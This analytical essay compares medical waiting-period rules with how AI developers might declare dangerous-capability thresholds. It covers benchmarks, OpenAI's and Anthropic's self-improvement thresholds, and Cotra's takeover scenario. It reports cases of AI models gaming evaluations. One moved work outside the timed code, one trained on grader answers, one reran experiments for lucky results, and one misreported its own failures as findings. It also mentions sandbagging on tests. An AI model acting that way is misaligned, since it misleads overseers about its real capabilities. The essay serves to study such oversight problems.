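With even odds at the start and a *q* of 10%, twenty failures lower the probability to about 11%. But testers rarely know *q*. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that their method cannot draw out the ability at all, perhaps because they have the wrong tools. Twenty failures then lower the probability only to 36%, and more failures can never bring it below a third.

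This is the menopause calculation with the two states swapped. A woman is certain to go without bleeding if her periods have ended for good, whereas AI tests are certain to show no sign of an ability if the AI lacks it.

With menopause and Ebola, people relax their precautions after a long enough silence, so a window that is too long errs on the side of safety. If a company took silence as the sign that a model had become dangerous, it would instead add stronger safeguards only when the window ended, so a longer window would leave a dangerous model under weak safeguards for longer.

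To copy the medical rule, we would need an event that happens regularly while a model is below the threshold and stops once the model crosses it. The two best candidates are people beating the model at something and people having to help it.

### When people can no longer beat the machine

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, has said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have arrived when people can no longer make tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. Like the one-year rule, this defines a threshold by something that stops happening, in this case the creation of new tasks that show a remaining gap between humans and AI.

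His tests also show how hard it is to tell when they have stopped. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its makers tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 99.9% and, in a closely related run, used fewer moves than the typical human on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected that people would still need fewer moves than AI.

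The 99.9% came from a setup that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. In ARC Prize's standard setup, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, Astra's best score was 62.7%. So the signal had almost disappeared in the first setup but was still clear in the standard one. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup too.

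Even a perfect score in both would not meet Chollet's condition, which covers every task people could make, not just those they have already made. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and it is looking for questions to build the next test around, such as how to measure open-ended innovation.

New tests also come out too rarely for their absence to serve as the signal. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. If new tests came out at random times, once a year on average, the formula for menstrual periods would give a 37% chance of a year without one, even if people could still make them easily. A rule based on Chollet's idea would need many people constantly looking for tasks.

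Other test makers fill some of the gap. In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, introduced a test based on a complicated board game, in which models struggled to learn from experience (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). But such tests may not stay difficult for long. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that the best models had gone in six months from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

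### When nobody has to help

A model that can't do a job alone needs people to correct its work or take over parts of it. If it learns to do the whole job, it no longer needs that help.

Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* lists milestones of this type from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One is an "automated coder" that could replace the entire software engineering staff of a leading AI project, and another is a system that could fully automate AI research. Todd suggests defining the second more precisely as the point at which progress would slow more if the project stopped using the AI than if it fired all its human researchers.

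Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, proposed a much more demanding milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, at the start of 2026. It is a completely self-sufficient AI population, which could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to run power plants, repair buildings, mine raw materials and manufacture chips, mostly by operating robots. Cotra thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

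Nobody can test this directly, so we would have to watch for the point when people stop being needed anywhere in the supply chain. Cotra expects that point to be unclear for a while. AI systems might do most of the research and robots much of the physical work, while people still do odd tasks, and nobody would know how hard those people would be to replace.

The presence of human workers doesn't reliably show that they are needed. A power company might keep its engineers because of habit or the law, long after machines could do their work. Cotra doubts that such obstacles would delay widespread adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities existed. But that is still a long delay, and a twelve-month window would begin only after it. A company could also dismiss its reviewers too early, and the corrections would stop although the model still needed them.

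Cotra chose self-sufficiency as her milestone because it is clearly connected to the danger of AI killing everyone. AI systems that did so before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But she says they might take control of the world while still depending on people for physical work, and that nobody should wait for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before adopting safety measures. So by her account, AI could become dangerous well before it stops needing human help.

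### A trial rule

Human advantage is easier to test than self-sufficiency, so it makes the better basis for a trial rule:

*A model has crossed the threshold in a stated field when twelve months have passed in which no expert panel has produced a task in that field that the best model fails.*

Under this rule as written, we would never declare that an AI had crossed the threshold, because a panel of biologists could always set a problem that neither the AI nor any biologist can solve. We therefore have to limit the rule to tasks that human experts can do. The rule has the same five parts as the medical one, but each is vaguer.

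Periods stop as a direct result of follicles running out. If the panel runs out of tasks, the model has most likely become at least as good as experts at everything in the field, which is different from being dangerous. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help, and it could do that while still losing to experts on many tasks.

A period is easy to recognize, but people can disagree about whether a model has failed. A panel would have to decide how many attempts the model gets and what software it can use. The two Astra scores differ by 37 points because of the software alone. The panel would also have to decide which model counts as the best. Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model (one anyone can download) six to seven months behind the top closed models in cybersecurity, and the strongest model of all may be one a company hasn't released.

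Safeguards can make a model seem less capable than it is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organizations that Anthropic has approved. If a panel gave Fable a hacking task and it refused, the panel might record a failure even though the model could do the task. Such refusals would restart the clock in the fields where the threshold matters most.

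The result also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. ARC Prize compares models with ordinary members of the public. Todd argues that beating randomly chosen people isn't very interesting, since employers hire specialists. He cites a Google DeepMind scheme that sets separate levels for matching the median skilled person, the top tenth and everyone. A reader of his essay objected that human ability depends on tools and time, since a mathematician with good software can do far more than one with a pencil. The panel could therefore make the signal last for years longer by giving its experts better software.

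Twelve months is a sensible window for menopause because the ovaries determine how often bleeding occurs. How often an AI's failures appear depends on how many tasks the panel tries, just as a polio-free year means little where nobody is looking for polio. Suppose the model would still fail one in every hundred tasks the panel might think of. If the panel tries five tasks a month for a year, it has a 0.99^60, or 55%, chance of finding no failure, so it would probably declare the threshold crossed when it hadn't been. To reduce that chance to 5%, it would have to try about 300 tasks. The rule should therefore count tasks instead of months.

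The effort spent getting the best out of the model matters too. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher picked three tasks from work at Epoch and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI agents to do each one. He wrote that he could have done a lot more to improve their performance. A panel that works hard to find tasks the model fails, but does little to help it succeed, will keep seeing failures after the model has crossed the threshold. A panel that does the reverse may declare the crossing too early. Developers would have an interest in both kinds of effort. For example, a developer that wanted to avoid stronger safeguards would welcome a panel that kept finding odd tasks for its model to fail.

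The model also changes during the window. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and had replaced it twice by November 9. A year without a failed task would probably cover several models, and the panel would not have tested any of them for the full year.

Besides refusals, the panel would have to leave out failures caused by broken software and tasks that depend on information the model never received. Todd also sets aside tasks whose value lies partly in having a person do them, such as some kinds of art. The panel would also have to discard successes on tasks whose answers the model had seen in training. Every exclusion requires judging why the model failed or succeeded, which is often harder than finding out why a woman's periods have stopped.

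A doctor dates menopause to the last period. The exact same rule for AI would date the crossing to the last failed task, but the model that failed it was still below the threshold. The crossing happened with the first later model that could do everything the panel tried. If that model came out in April and the one-year wait ended the following March, people would have been using it throughout under safeguards meant for a weaker model.

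### The evidence from November 2026

Epoch AI came close to testing this rule when it tried AI models on its own work, with employees as the experts. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% on a task would have meant Epoch could hand it over.

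A result that meets 65% of the requirements still fails under the trial rule, and Hong and colleagues say that the work on every one of these tasks would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. They also warn that 65% does not mean automation is two-thirds complete, since the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. The models generally did better on well-defined work such as coding than on tasks that called for judgment.

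Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping the task doesn't affect the trial rule, which needs only one failure to restart the clock. But removing tasks as models master them holds down the average score, which matters to anyone using it to follow progress.

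A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center, so on that task the signal had stopped by the contractor standard but not by the employee standard.

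The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. It measures how many of its 240 real freelance projects an AI agent completes at least as well as a human professional did. The first results came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the scores up to mid-2026, and Anthropic published the latest score on November 9.

| Results published | Best score | Model |
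|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | Best agent at launch |
| Early 2026 | 4.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Mid-2026 | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Part of the rise came from improvements the Center for AI Safety made to the software around the models for its mid-2026 tests. Even so, the best model's 41.3% means it completed 99 of 240 projects and failed 141 that human professionals had done, so the count under the trial rule would not have started.

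The failures are becoming less common, as periods do before menopause, and this trend is more informative than the rule. Under a rule that requires failures to stop completely, 141 failures and one failure give the same result. The result would therefore have been the same in October 2025, when the best agent failed 234 projects, as it was in November 2026.

### Dangerous in one field, mediocre in others

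These tests measure whether AI can do most work as well as people can, and a model may be dangerous long before that. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered its Mythos model too disruptive for any existing safeguards and let only a handful of organizations use it. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the freelance projects, so Anthropic had judged models of this class too dangerous for general release when they would have failed most of those projects.

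OpenAI's Astra is an even clearer case. On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. Yet Astra scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's table of November results. If OpenAI had waited until people no longer had any advantage over Astra at ordinary work, it would have waited for something with little bearing on whether the model could break into a computer.

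One reason for the difference may be that a computer attack either works or doesn't. Hong and colleagues found that models did best on clearly defined tasks, and developers can train a model on such tasks more easily when a program can check the result. Designing a clear chart requires taste, which is harder to check. If this explanation is right, people may keep their advantage longest in work that has little to do with the danger.

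Confining the rule to one field removes this problem, but the wait remains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Suppose the wait began with that score, and no panel finds a hacking task that experts can do and Astra can't before it ends. The trial rule would not count the threshold as crossed until the fall of 2027, about a year after OpenAI did so based on the abilities the model had shown.

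## Which AI thresholds are already defined by looking back?

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a threshold that depends partly on how fast AI has improved over some past period. Both thresholds concern AI self-improvement, meaning AI that does the research needed to build better AI. Each improvement could speed up the next, so new dangers could appear faster than people could find and deal with them. Both companies look for a stretch of unusually fast progress, which makes their rules the closest existing counterparts to the one-year rule. The trial rule instead waited for human advantages to disappear.

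### OpenAI's lagging indicator

In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI sets two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches High if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can improve itself through fully automated research. OpenAI accepts either of two signs that a model has reached Critical:

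- The leading indicator is an AI agent that works as a research scientist at a superhuman level.
- The lagging indicator is a model that brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. This implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. At four weeks each, the company would complete six or seven generations in six months, compared with about one at the 2024 pace.

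OpenAI requires strong security controls at the High level. It describes this level as an early milestone, by which it should already have made significant progress on the safety research and security needed for the Critical level. It would halt further development at Critical, as it would for biology.

OpenAI may be about to change these rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), it promised to "evolve" the framework and extend the company's approach beyond it. The announcement covers monitoring, alignment and security during training but does not mention the self-improvement threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the framework dates from 2023.

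Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI was still using the existing framework to classify Astra's hacking ability. In late September, the company said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for its new training practices. It does not seem to have published a replacement since, so the lagging indicator is probably still in force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for regulators, has a risk tier for loss of control but none named for self-improvement.

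### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research several times. It added the threshold in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it dramatically sped up progress. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out the lower level. It concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that level, but said such assessments were "more subjective than we would like."

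Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new test for a speed-up was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either a doubling of progress in what AI can do or a doubling of researchers' productivity. On April 2, Anthropic said it meant the first.

Suppose AI tools let every researcher do twice as much work, but their experiments still have to share the same number of chips. If the pace of progress grows with the square root of research effort, it will rise by only about 40%, and researchers would have to become four times as productive to double it. The square root is an invented example, but Anthropic makes the general point that doubling research inputs does not necessarily double the output.

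The version in force since July 8, 2026 no longer mentions 2018–2024. A model now meets the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" that AI's overall capabilities are improving at double the normal rate.

It defines "normal" by two rates, and the new rate has to be double both of them. One is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to AI research. The other is the fastest rate it has observed under those conditions over at least three model generations. Suppose AI used to improve by at most 10 points a year on some scale, and without AI's help it would now improve by only 6, perhaps because the easy ideas have run out. If AI's help raises the rate to 14, progress is more than twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but the threshold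 is not met because it requires 20 points a year.

This example resembles the problem that led to the July revision. People at Anthropic had asked whether the threshold would count as crossed if AI's contribution were large but overall progress was constant or slowing. The company decided it would not, because progress might then continue at the same pace. The threshold is meant to mark the start of a self-reinforcing process, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize."

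It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automating research, rather than from more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. And the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic measures progress by multiplying gains. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, models improve as if computing power had grown ninefold. A year at double speed brings two normal years of progress, equivalent to 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

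### The same five parts

| Part of the rule | Menopause | OpenAI's lagging indicator | Anthropic's acceleration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Ovaries have stopped for good | A model can improve itself without people | AI progress has begun to feed on itself |
| Signal | Bleeding, which has to be absent | New generations in a fifth of the 2024 time | Overall capabilities improving at double the normal rate |
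| Window | Twelve months | "Several months" | None stated for the new trend |
| Exclusions | Pregnancy, hysterectomy, some medicines and others | The model must have caused the speed-up | More staff, more computing, general productivity |
| Dating back | To the last period | None stated | None stated |

Both AI rules require a fast trend to be present, whereas the menopause rule requires periods to be absent for a year. The AI rules are therefore more like the rule for the early menopausal transition, which requires a second irregular cycle because one could be a fluke.

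A single short gap between generations of AI models could also be a fluke. If new generations came out at random, 20 weeks apart on average, the chance of the next one arriving within four weeks would be 1 − exp(−4/20), or 18%. The chance of three such gaps in a row would be only 0.6%. Companies plan their releases, so the gaps are not random, but three gaps this short, about twelve weeks in total, would probably be enough to rule out luck.

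A better reason to wait longer is that a burst of progress may be temporary. In the same framework, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it develop and release better models more often than ever. A new training method like that can shorten the gaps between models for a while, even if no model does the research. OpenAI's rule counts a speedup only if the model caused it, but gives no method for determining the cause. Anthropic does list the other explanations it would have to consider, much as a doctor considers pregnancy when a patient's periods stop.

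A wrong declaration is also harder to detect for AI than for menopause. If a woman has a normal period in month fourteen, her doctor knows that her ovaries had not stopped. But AI progress could slow down in month fourteen even if the earlier speed-up was real, and the models it produced would still be as capable as before.

Neither company says how it would date the crossing, which matters for models already in use. If OpenAI declared in December that progress had been five times as fast since June, the model that caused the speed-up must have existed in June. The company would have to ask what that model, and any it helped build, had been doing for six months under weaker safeguards.

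### How much progress happens during the wait?

The most detailed criticism of OpenAI's rule is a May 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. Its main objection is that the lagging indicator comes too late, because about three years' worth of progress could happen before the indicator appears.

The calculation uses six months for "several months". If progress jumps from normal speed to five times normal speed and stays there, six months produce 5 × 6 = 30 months of ordinary progress, or two and a half years, which the post rounds up. Assuming a sudden jump leaves out any progress made while the speed was rising. If the speed rose steadily from normal to fivefold over the two months before the window began, those two months would add six months of ordinary progress, for a total of three years. A six-month rise would bring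 the total to four years.

The next table applies the same calculation to shorter and slower speed-ups. The last column uses Anthropic's illustrative figure of ninefold growth in a normal year.

| Speed | Time at that speed | Equivalent ordinary progress | Growth in effective computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months | 6 months | 3× |
| Five times normal | 3 months | 15 months | 16× |
| Five times normal | 6 months | 30 months | 243× |
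| Twice normal | 12 months | 24 months | 81× |

OpenAI could answer that the lagging indicator is only a backup, since the leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, would trigger the threshold without any wait. The post objects that acting only once an agent is better than the best human researchers is already too late. Its more serious objection is that OpenAI names no test or method for deciding when an agent is superhuman, so the company may end up relying on the backup.

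The High level does give an earlier warning, but it requires only security controls, and nothing in it makes OpenAI slow down.

#### Would a lower threshold be quicker?

According to the post, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling rather than a fivefold speed-up. The lower threshold would be reached sooner if progress sped up gradually, but a smaller speed-up takes longer to confirm.

Suppose a company measures AI progress at regular intervals, each time with a random error of about the same size, and fits a straight line to the results. A longer window improves the estimate of the line's slope in two ways, by adding measurements and by spreading them further apart. The error in the slope therefore shrinks quickly, in proportion to *w*^(−3/2) for a window of length *w*. If *s* is the new speed as a multiple of the normal one, the window needed to tell them apart is proportional to

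(*s* − 1)^(−2/3)

For a fivefold speed-up, *s* − 1 is 4, and for a doubling it is 1, so confirming the doubling takes 4^(2/3), or about 2.5, times as long. If the fivefold speed-up takes six months to confirm, the doubling takes about 15 months. At double speed, 15 months bring 30 months of ordinary progress, the same as six months at five times normal speed.

So if a company waits until it has observed the trend, nearly as much progress happens during the window under the lower threshold as under the higher one. This comparison favors the fivefold rule, because it leaves out the need to distinguish five times normal speed from, say, four times. The lower threshold does help afterwards. If a company takes three months to put new safeguards in place, it will see six months of ordinary progress in that time at double speed, and fifteen months at five times normal speed.

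### What should the companies measure?

A threshold based on the rate of progress has some advantages. Tests of research ability depend on how well the testers draw it out, and OpenAI is studying whether models might deliberately do badly on them. Faster progress would be visible even if the tests missed its cause, or if no single model was superhuman but many models together had taken over most of the research. A single number, such as twice the normal rate, would also be easy for several companies to adopt and for outsiders to compare.

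OpenAI's "1/5th" and Anthropic's "double" are better than the vague thresholds that Stelling and colleagues criticized, but a number is useful only if people agree on what to count. According to the LessWrong post, OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to judge whether two improvements are equivalent, or say how long "several months" is. A company could shorten the gaps between generations by releasing smaller updates under new names, or avoid the threshold by deciding that a large update wasn't a new generation.

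This criticism is awkward for OpenAI because one of its conditions for tracking a type of risk is being able to measure the relevant abilities.

Anthropic's "aggregate capabilities" has a similar weakness, because a company could calculate it from many different sets of tests. If a model improved quickly at coding but slowly at judging which experiments are worth running, its overall rate of improvement would depend on how much weight each ability got.

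Even a well-studied part of AI progress is hard to measure. The post cites an Epoch AI estimate of how fast developers are learning to train models more efficiently, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The upper bound is about three times the lower. The post uses this range to suggest that even a fivefold speed-up might be within the uncertainty, since recent gains have come from kinds of training that are harder to measure. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for Anthropic, because a doubling is much easier to miss, or to imagine, than a fivefold speed-up.

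#### A task of two months

The post proposes that OpenAI instead halt development when a model's time horizon reaches two months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, regularly publishes estimates of it. The proposed threshold is two months because that is about how long a good researcher working without AI needs to write a paper that a leading AI conference will accept. By the post's own account, the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

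This threshold needs no waiting period, because testers could measure a new model's time horizon before its release and know the same day whether it was over the limit. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, as the post assumes, models would reach the limit about two years after the post was written.

However, even this rule needs a clearer unit, because "two months" could mean about 350 hours of full-time work or about 1,460 hours on the calendar. The difference is about two doublings, so the two readings would trigger the halt about seven months apart. The proposal is easier to check than OpenAI's rule but less directly tied to the danger of self-improvement, because a model could complete long tasks half the time and still be poor at choosing which research to do.

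### Who declares the crossing?

Doctors have no particular reason to want a patient to be past menopause or not, but an AI company has a strong reason not to find that its model has crossed a threshold, especially if it would then have to stop developing the model.

OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, self-improvement was the only tracked category in GPT-5.5's safety documentation that had no outside evaluators. OpenAI used several for biology and cybersecurity, including the US government's AI testing center. The post recommends that independent bodies decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

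Anthropic makes more use of outsiders, though its rule is partly circular. It must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that matters to the risk. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the self-improvement threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model hasn't crossed it, the rule doesn't require the review that might catch the mistake. An oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust partly remedies this because it can ask for a review at any time. It must also approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company.

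In practice, Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 report without waiting for a crossing. METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. A disagreement like this could not come to light in an entirely internal process.

#### What the declaration commits them to

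OpenAI commits to more at its fivefold threshold than Anthropic does at its doubling, though OpenAI's threshold looks lax by comparison. OpenAI says it will halt development, while Anthropic plans security research, much more thorough logging of its AI development, and systematic tests of its models' behavior. Anthropic also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

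The formula for waiting periods suggests why OpenAI and Anthropic might differ. A mistaken halt would be very expensive, so OpenAI has reason to ask for strong evidence first. Anthropic loses little by starting extra logging early. A company could set a low threshold for measures like logging and a higher one for a halt. OpenAI's High level comes close to this, except that it requires so little.

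Both companies' commitments also depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI can reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without similar protection, a provision the LessWrong post calls an "escape hatch". OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. Anthropic promises to delay development when it is clearly ahead, or when every competitor with a similar model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Neither promise applies if its competitors are close behind and lack such measures, although Anthropic says it may still choose to pause.

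### "Observe or expect"

The words "or expect" make Anthropic's threshold very different from the one-year rule. Anthropic can declare its threshold crossed because it expects progress to double, without first waiting through a year of fast progress, whereas a doctor can't declare menopause just because she expects a woman's periods to stop soon.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. By the time a model's test scores show faster progress, the research that produced the model is already finished.

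Acting on a forecast reduces the delay but makes the declaration harder to check. In the filing, Anthropic does not say which future models it had in mind, how much it expected progress to speed up, or when.

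## What happened when Anthropic measured whether AI progress had sped up?

Seven months before Anthropic announced that it had met its acceleration threshold, it measured a speed-up that looked large enough but decided that it didn't count. The threshold at the time was roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automated research. Anthropic reported the measurement in its *System Card* (2026), which describes the abilities and safety of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners because of its hacking ability.

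### Turning many tests into one score

To see whether progress has sped up, we need a scale that covers both old and new models. No single test will do, because old models fail a hard test completely and new ones get nearly full marks on an easy one. Anthropic combines many tests using *item response theory*, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, both on the same scale. In the standard form of the theory, a model's expected score on a test is

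expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* sets how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. A computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. A model doesn't have to take every test, because its results on a few tests of known difficulty are enough to place it.

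Suppose a test has a difficulty of 140 and *a* is 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 scores 50%, one at 150 scores 88%, one at 160 scores 98% and one at 170 scores 99.8%. Going from 140 to 150 raises the score by 38 percentage points, while going from 160 to 170 raises it by less than two. A test that a model has almost mastered therefore gives little information about how capable the model is.

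Anthropic added its own unpublished tests to Epoch AI's public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and called the result the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. The April version used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's data, and hundreds of tests, mostly Anthropic's own. Most of the tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score uncertain.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's blog post, relates AECI points to METR's time horizon. When AECI rises steadily, the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, so doubling the slope of AECI would halve the doubling time. From this relationship, the post predicted time horizons of about 19 hours for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's next model, and 40 hours for Mythos Preview.

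The post also points out a mistake in Anthropic's first AECI chart. Epoch fixes its scale by giving one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130, and Anthropic had given that score to a later version with the same name. If the mistake only shifted or stretched the scale, it did not affect the measured speed-up, because stretching the scale multiplies both slopes by the same factor.

### Two lines and a breakpoint

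Anthropic plotted AECI over time, using only models that had set a company record. It chose one model as a breakpoint, fitted a straight line to the scores on each side of it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores have been rising twice as fast since the breakpoint. Anthropic did this with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint.

An invented example shows why the choice matters. A company releases models in months 0, 6, 12 and 18, with scores of 100, 106, 112 and 118, a steady gain of one point a month. In month 21 it releases a model that scores 127. If both lines include the breakpoint model, the ratios are as follows.

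| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a month) | Later slope (points a month) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Month 12 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Month 18 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

An earlier breakpoint mixes the jump with more months of ordinary progress. The company would meet a threshold of 2 only with the latest of the three breakpoints, where the later line is based on just two models. The ratio also depends on the release date. If the company had held the same model back until month 24, the ratio would have been 1.5 instead of 3.0.

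Anthropic's ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the breakpoint, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier slope hardly changed, so almost all of the difference came from the line fitted after the breakpoint.

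Anthropic tried removing groups of tests and models to see whether the ratio would change. It also repeated the analysis as of each earlier release date, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. It found that the size of the bend varied significantly with such changes, and said it was most uncertain about which tests to include. It could have avoided one source of variation by fixing the breakpoint in advance, as doctors do with the twelve-month window for menopause.

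### Why the speed-up didn't count

Anthropic's most direct evidence was about what caused the gains. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that they had made them without significant help from AI. It gave outside reviewers more detail but could not publish it because the research was sensitive, so the public cannot check the most important part of the argument.

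Anthropic also pointed out that the slope measures past progress. Whatever sped up the development of Mythos Preview came before the model existed, so any AI help came from older models. This is a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but it doesn't rule out that AI had already begun to speed up its own development. It also means that a slope can never show in time how the newest model will affect the pace of research.

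#### Does fourfold productivity mean faster progress?

In another staff survey, respondents said on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that this productivity gain less than doubled the overall pace of progress. It said that doubling the pace this way would take a gain roughly ten times as large.

We can work backwards from that estimate by assuming that the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity. If doubling the pace takes a 40-fold gain in productivity, the power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only about 30%. If the power were 0.5 (a square root), as in the earlier example of researchers who share a fixed number of chips, a fourfold gain would double the pace and Anthropic would have reached its threshold. The conclusion depends heavily on this power, and Anthropic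 did not give its value in the card.

The fourfold figure is also shaky. Anthropic later described the survey as an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses and warned that quick answers to this kind of question were unlikely to be reliable.

Finally, staff had made several early claims that Mythos Preview had produced a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic looked into them and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it mostly checked claims of impressive work. It would not have found contributions that nobody had noticed.

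### Tests that were too easy, and surveys that were too small

Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to rule out dangerous ability, because a model that failed them probably couldn't speed up AI research very much. By April, Mythos Preview had passed all but one of the levels Anthropic had set. The exception was a compiler-writing task, on which it scored 77% against a level of 90%. Another task was to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speed-up would take a person about 40 hours, and Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up.

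Failing one of these tests was informative, as a period is, but a pass, like a missed period, has several possible explanations. A model may pass because the task is unusually clear and easy to check, and still be poor at ordinary research. It may also cheat. On one task, Mythos Preview moved its work outside the part of the program the test timed, and on another it trained on the answers the grader would use. Anthropic excluded such runs.

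Anthropic relied mainly on its experience of using the model because the tests were no longer useful. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In one example, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them reruns of identical code, to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic admitted that the basis for this judgment was hard to convey to outsiders.

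Anthropic also surveyed 18 staff. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as they had after its previous survey.

#### METR's review of the earlier survey

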